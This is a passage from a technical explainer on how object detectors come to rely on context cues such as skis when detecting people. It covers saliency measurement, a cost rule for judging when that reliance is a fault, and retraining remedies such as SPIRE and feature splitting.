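| Skis | 2% | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Background | 88% | 0.99 | −0.01, counted as 0 |
| **Share of saliency on the body** | | **16%** | **96%** |

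In the raw map, only 16% of the saliency falls on the body, because the background is so large. After the baseline is subtracted, the share is 96%. A tester who used the raw map could wrongly conclude that the detector relied mostly on the surroundings.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove random noise. If the weights of 5,000 masks vary as much as those in the example, the value of each irrelevant pixel has a standard error of about 0.011. Setting negative values to zero leaves the positive half of this noise, which averages about 0.004 over the whole image. The skis contribute 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003, so background noise could account for more of the saliency than the skis do. Running D-RISE twice with different masks would show how much of the map is stable.

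An object's share of the saliency depends on its area as well as its pixel values. In the example, each ski pixel has a fifth of the value of a body pixel, but the skis receive only about 4% of the total because they are small. A map with the same value everywhere would put 40% of its saliency on a person who fills 40% of the image and 1% on one who fills 1%. People in a cohort should therefore take up similar amounts of the image, and the tester should report the average value per pixel as well as the share. Blurred masks also spread saliency across outlines, which lowers the share most for people who appear small in the image.

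A simpler measure is the pointing game, which checks whether the single strongest pixel lies on the object. Across all COCO classes, D-RISE's strongest pixel for YOLOv3 was inside the object's box for 96.6% of detections and inside its outline for 84.6%. This is little help in judging reliance on skis, because the strongest pixel can be on the body even when the skis contribute a lot. Petsiuk and colleagues note that the pointing game is based on the assumption that a detector uses only the object itself. A low result could mean that the map is poor or that it correctly shows the detector using context.

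Dreyer and colleagues tested their measure, the share of a channel's relevance that falls outside the box, by corrupting the background and recording how much each channel's relevance changed. The correlation between the share and this change was 0.71 for YOLOv6 and 0.80 for YOLOv5, so the share was informative but far from exact. A similar check for skis would compare each skier's map with the change in her "person" score after the skis are removed. If the skiers with the most saliency on their skis don't tend to have the largest drops in score, the maps are a poor guide to how much the detector relies on the skis.

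## Deciding whether reliance is a fault and reducing it

If the tests show that skis raise a detector's "person" score, the detector doesn't necessarily need fixing, because skis are real evidence of a person. Without that evidence, it might miss distant skiers it now finds. The reliance becomes a fault when skis often appear without people, or people without skis, where the detector is used, and the resulting errors outweigh the benefit.

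### What context adds

Gupta, Hariharan and Malik (2015), in *Exploring Person Context and Local Scene Context for Object Detection*, gave Fast R-CNN extra information about context and measured the gain on COCO. For each person already found in the image, one of their models predicts whether any of 15 accessories, such as a bat or skis, is attached to them, and where. A batter's pose can then help locate a bat that is too blurred to recognise on its own.

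With this model, AP averaged over the 15 accessories rose from 31.4 to 32.8 out of 100, a relative gain of about 4.5%. More than half of the gain came from baseball bats (21.4 to 27.7) and gloves (37.5 to 43.2). Skis rose only from 11.6 to 12.5.

A second model uses the 15 image regions that most clearly contain an object, plus the whole image. It raised AP over all classes from 41.9 to 42.8, a relative gain of 2%. For objects smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, AP rose from 14.0 to 15.7, a relative gain of 12%.

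The two models barely raised AP for people, from 60.0 to 60.1 with the first and 60.2 with the second. When Gupta and colleagues added the correct boxes to the detector's candidates, the second model raised AP for people from 75.2 to 76.4, so a shortage of good candidates had probably limited the earlier gain. These gains are in addition to any benefit the original detector already got from context, so they don't measure how much it relied on context.

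In 2019, Pato and colleagues rescored each box using the other detections, which raised overall AP by up to a point. But AP for people fell by 0.2 points on average across four detectors and improved for none of them. Annotators often leave people in crowds unlabelled, and they noticed that their model lowered the scores of uncertain boxes in such images, which may explain the loss.

Rescoring also helped large objects more than small ones. With one version of Faster R-CNN, AP rose from 46.6 to 48.7 for large objects and from 21.6 to 21.8 for small ones. Rescoring can't recover a small object that has no box, so these numbers don't contradict the 2015 result.

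Newer evidence suggests that small objects depend more on their surroundings. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds with blurry noise, the share of objects with a candidate box fell by 8.4% overall and by 22.0% for small objects. Poor cut-out edges could have contributed to the larger drop for small objects, and the figures combine all object classes rather than covering people alone.

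### When the help turns to harm

A cue that works well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on others. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* describes a classifier that distinguishes photographs of runways from those of streets. Photographs of runways usually include aeroplanes, and erasing the aeroplanes changed the classifier's answer for 50.7% of the runway photographs. Its AP was 95.0 on test images with the usual mix, but 48.9 on a balanced distribution, where aeroplanes appear in half of the images of each kind. Testing only on the usual mix would have given little sign of the problem.

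Overall AP can also hide differences between detectors. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran their five detectors on COCO-O, a test set that includes paintings, cartoons and sketches, and all five lost between 49.6% and 50.8% of their AP. But on the edited photographs in *ContextShift*, the rise in missed objects ranged from 23.5% to 71.8%. Anyone choosing a detector for a place where misses could cause serious harm would need the figures for missed objects.

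### A rule for deciding

The decision depends on the people and objects the detector will meet. Over some fixed period, let *N*<sub>skis</sub> be the number of people with skis, *N*<sub>none</sub> the number without, and *E* the number of images that show skis but no people. The tester also needs three effects of the reliance:

- *g*, the share of people with skis whom the detector finds only because of the skis
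- *d*, the share of people without skis whom it misses because it learned to depend on them
- *h*, the hallucination gap, in false people per image

If a missed person costs *C*<sub>miss</sub> and a false person costs *C*<sub>false</sub>, the reliance does more harm than good when

$$C_{\text{false}}\,h\,E + C_{\text{miss}}\,d\,N_{\text{none}} > C_{\text{miss}}\,g\,N_{\text{skis}}$$

The removal test estimates *g*, and the cohorts without people give *h*. Estimating *d* requires a second detector trained on data without the pairing.

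The invented example below applies the rule to one detector in two places, with *g* = 4%, *d* = 2% and *h* = 0.15.

| Per 1,000 images | Rescue camera on a slope | Alarm in a ski-storage room |
|---|---|---|
| People with skis | 2,000 | 10 |
| People without skis | 500 | 0 |
| Images with skis but no people | 20 | 990 |
| Extra people found because of skis | 80 | 0.4 |
| Extra people missed without skis | 10 | 0 |
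| Extra false people | 3 | 148.5 |

On the slope, relying on skis helps the detector find a net 70 more people and adds three false alarms. The reliance is worth keeping there unless a false alarm is more than about 23 times as bad as a miss. In the storage room, it adds nearly 150 false alarms and helps find less than half a person, so it is worth keeping only if a miss is more than about 370 times as bad as a false alarm. Even that overstates the benefit, because people in a small room are large and clear, and the detector probably doesn't need skis to find them.

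The same detector is therefore acceptable in one place and faulty in the other. Uncertainty in the measurements doesn't change the result for the storage room unless misses are extremely harmful. If the true value of *h* were anywhere from 0.09 to 0.21, there would still be between 89 and 208 false alarms.

But counting every missed person equally can give the wrong answer. A skier who falls hard often loses both skis, and a rescue camera exists largely to find people like that. If missing someone without skis is more than eight times as bad as missing someone with them, the ten extra misses outweigh the 80 extra people found. The tester should then weight misses in the two groups separately.

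If the only problem is that the detector reports people who aren't there, raising the confidence threshold at the affected camera may be enough, provided the false boxes score lower than the boxes on real people there. Otherwise, the detector needs different training.

### Collecting photographs that break the pairing

The most direct remedy is to add photographs of skis without people, and with no "person" labels, to the training set. Training then penalises the detector each time it reports a person in one of these photographs.

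We can estimate from the COCO counts how many photographs this would take. COCO has only 38 images of skis without people, so the presence of skis multiplies the odds that an image contains a person by about 70. Adding about 230 such photographs would remove most of this imbalance by reducing the factor to 10. Reducing it to 1, so that skis no longer indicate whether an image contains a person, would take about 2,770 in total.

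These figures describe the data, not a detector's behaviour. Which photographs are added matters as much as how many. Pictures of skis in shop displays may do little to prevent false detections when skis lie flat in snow. The new photographs should include the arrangements in which the detector reported a person who wasn't there during the tests.

Results from Singh and colleagues suggest that deleting photographs of skiers would be a mistake, even though it would be easier. The researchers tried several simple remedies on their classifier's 20 most biased categories, which don't include "person".

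| Training | AP with the companion | AP without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.2 | 24.5 |
| Remove images that show both | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| Give images without the companion ten times the weight | 60.8 | 30.4 |

Removing the images that showed objects with the things they usually appear beside made the classifier much worse at recognising objects in that setting, because it had lost most of its examples. Giving extra weight to the images without those things did less damage, but it can't add variety. A detector that sees the same 38 photographs of skis without a person more often might memorise them.

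### Retraining on edited images with SPIRE

When new photographs are hard to find, edited copies of existing ones can take their place. SPIRE, the method that supplied the four cohorts, adds and removes objects in these copies until the cue no longer predicts the target.

Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a training set of 200 images in which 90 contain both objects, 10 contain only the target, 10 contain only the other object, and 90 contain neither. The edits below use rackets as the target and people as the other object.

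| Image contains | Original images | Edited copies added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | None | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 40 with the person removed, 40 with a racket added | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 40 with the racket removed, 40 with a person added | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | None | 90 |

Before the edits, 90% of the images with a person contained a racket, compared with 10% of those without. Afterwards, half of each group did, so the presence of a person no longer predicted whether an image contained a racket. An earlier method by Shetty and colleagues removes one of the two objects at random from each image, without aiming for a particular balance. Starting from the same 200 images, it would leave rackets in 62% of the images with people and 33% of those without.

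Fully balancing the dataset isn't practical when both objects are rare, because the edited copies could outnumber the originals by 100 to 1. For such datasets, SPIRE adds equal numbers of copies with the target erased and copies with the other object erased, using just enough to make the target equally common with and without the other object.

Applying this rule to people and skis in all of COCO's labelled images would require about 2,656 copies with the skiers erased and 2,656 with the skis erased. People would then appear in 54% of the images with skis and 54% of those without. Only 3,164 COCO images show both, so most of them would need both kinds of copy.

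Plumb and colleagues tested the method on their COCO classifier by retraining its final layer to correct all the patterns they had found. AP on the balanced distributions rose from 46.2 to 47.3, while AP on ordinary COCO images fell from 64.1 to 63.7. The average recall gap shrank by 14.2% and the average hallucination gap by 28.1%, so most of the reliance remained. Outside COCO, AP rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on UnRel and from 20.3 to 20.7 on SpatialSense, but the SpatialSense gain was no larger than the variation between runs.

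SPIRE worked much better on the runway classifier, whose balanced AP rose from 48.9 to 83.2 while its ordinary AP fell from 95.0 to 92.8. These tests don't show whether SPIRE would help a person detector, because they all used classifiers and none of the nine COCO patterns in the main results has "person" as the target.

### Separating the features of an object from its context

Singh and colleagues changed the training procedure and left the photographs alone. Just before its final layer, their classifier describes an image with a long list of numbers called features. They divided this list into two halves at random:

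1. When skis appear with a person, the classifier learns from both halves as usual.
2. When skis appear without a person, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights attached to the first half.
3. The method gives these rarer images more weight, equal to the square root of the number of images with the companion divided by the number without it. For skis, this is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.
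4. At test time, the classifier uses both halves for every image.

The first half therefore has to recognise skis from the skis themselves, while the second half can use the skier. AP rose from 24.5 to 28.8 on images without the companion object and barely changed on images with it, from 66.2 to 66.0. The gain for skis alone was 24.2 points, but this is based on only nine images.

Another of their methods discouraged the classifier from using the same part of an image for both categories. It raised AP on images without the companion only to 26.4 and lowered AP on images with the companion to 64.9. They suggest the method may have prevented the classifier from using helpful pixels around the companion.

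The feature-splitting result may not carry over to other settings. When Plumb and colleagues applied the method to their own COCO classifier, balanced AP fell from 46.2 to 44.7. They used a smaller network and a different set of object pairs, and results varied considerably between runs.

Singh and colleagues tested only classifiers and left detection for future work. Their method also seems poorly suited to the person class. If the target is "person" and the companion object is skis, the method would give special treatment to people without skis, who already make up most of the training data. Photographs of unattended skis are the ones that could teach a detector not to report a person who isn't there, but they would get no special treatment.

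### Retraining a detector on shifted images

Zlotnikov and colleagues tested a remedy by retraining the detector YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 edited copies. They trained a separate version for each kind of edit, which either replaced the background or made an object smaller, made it larger, rotated it or moved it.

On 990 unedited test images, AP at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 87.7 to between 88.8 and 90.3, and misses per image fell by 8.9% to 21.1%. These are probably the same improvement reported twice, because AP (on a scale from 0 to 1) and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version.

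The retrained detectors also returned 22% to 36% more boxes, and Zlotnikov and colleagues don't report how many of the extra boxes were false. With new backgrounds, boxes rose by 36% while misses fell only from 0.123 to 0.101 per image. Most of the extra boxes therefore can't be newly found objects, and must be duplicates, false detections or boxes on things that nobody labelled. If a detector already reports people who aren't there, this retraining could make it do so more often.

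It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from breaking the link between objects and their surroundings. Shrinking an object within its own photograph helped slightly more than giving it a new background. All versions trained for 40 passes through their data, so the versions with edited copies got about 9% more training. Their gains were also all measured against a single baseline run, which could have been worse than usual by chance.

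Training on new backgrounds did little to improve the detector's performance on other kinds of change. Zlotnikov and colleagues report an advantage of 11.3 points on changes the detector had not trained on, but they average the retrained detector's scores over four kinds of change and the baseline's over five. Averaging both over the same four reduces the advantage to about 0.8 points.

COCO's training images include people, but the results combine all classes and don't show whether detection of people improved. None of the edits removed only the skis or only the skier. A tester who wants to reduce a person detector's reliance on skis would need image copies edited for that purpose.

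### New shortcuts from the remedy

A model trained on edited images can learn to recognise the editing. If a tester covers the person with a grey box in many photographs of rackets and adds only those copies to the training set, every image with a grey box will contain a racket. The model can then use the box as a new cue for rackets. Where possible, SPIRE avoids this by adding equal numbers of edited images with and without the target.

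That balance may not be enough for a detector, because it also learns where objects are. In copies with the skier erased, the filled area lies above the skis, where a "person" box would go. The detector could learn that filled areas contain no person, without learning anything about skis. It would then do well on edited images and still report people above real unattended skis. Filling areas of similar size elsewhere, including next to people, would make a filled area a weaker sign that no person is there. Adding real photographs of unattended skis would help more.

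A remedy can also shift the reliance to another cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this with image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In their training images, both the background and a second object tended to match the type of car, so a classifier could use either as a shortcut. Methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut often increased reliance on the other. Li and colleagues did not test person detectors, but skis and snow are a similar pair of possible cues.

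For example, if all the new photographs of unattended skis come from shops, the detector could learn that skis indicate a person only when there is snow. It would then pass a test on shop displays but still falsely detect a person when skis are left unattended on a slope. The training set needs unattended skis in snow, people in snow without skis, and empty snow scenes.

### Testing the retrained detector

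The retrained detector should go through the same cohort test as the original, using unedited photographs. Plumb and colleagues measure their gaps only on natural images because a model could recognise the editing in altered ones. The test can't include photographs used in retraining, or near-copies from the same place or burst. The tester should set aside some photographs of unattended skis before retraining begins, and run both detectors on them.

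The two detectors also need comparable thresholds. Retraining can raise or lower all the scores, so a threshold of 0.5 may no longer mean the same thing. The results below are invented.

| Detector | Recall with skis | Recall without skis | False people per image, skis only | False people per image, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 0.50 | 92% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Retrained, threshold 0.50 | 94% | 91% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
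| Retrained, threshold 0.58 | 91% | 88% | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the hallucination gap falls from 0.15 to 0.03, but partly because the retrained detector reports more false people in empty scenes. The comparison is fairer if the tester raises the retrained detector's threshold until its value in the last column matches the original detector's. The gap is then 0.02, recall without skis is unchanged, and recall with skis is one point lower. The tester can put this loss of recall into the decision rule, along with the new rate of false people.

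A one-point difference could also come from chance in training. Plumb and colleagues average their COCO results over eight runs, and a tester should retrain at least a few times before trusting a small change. The retest should also include the cues most likely to replace skis, such as snow, poles and jackets on a rack. If the detector now reports people who aren't there beside one of these, the next training set should also include photographs of it without a person.
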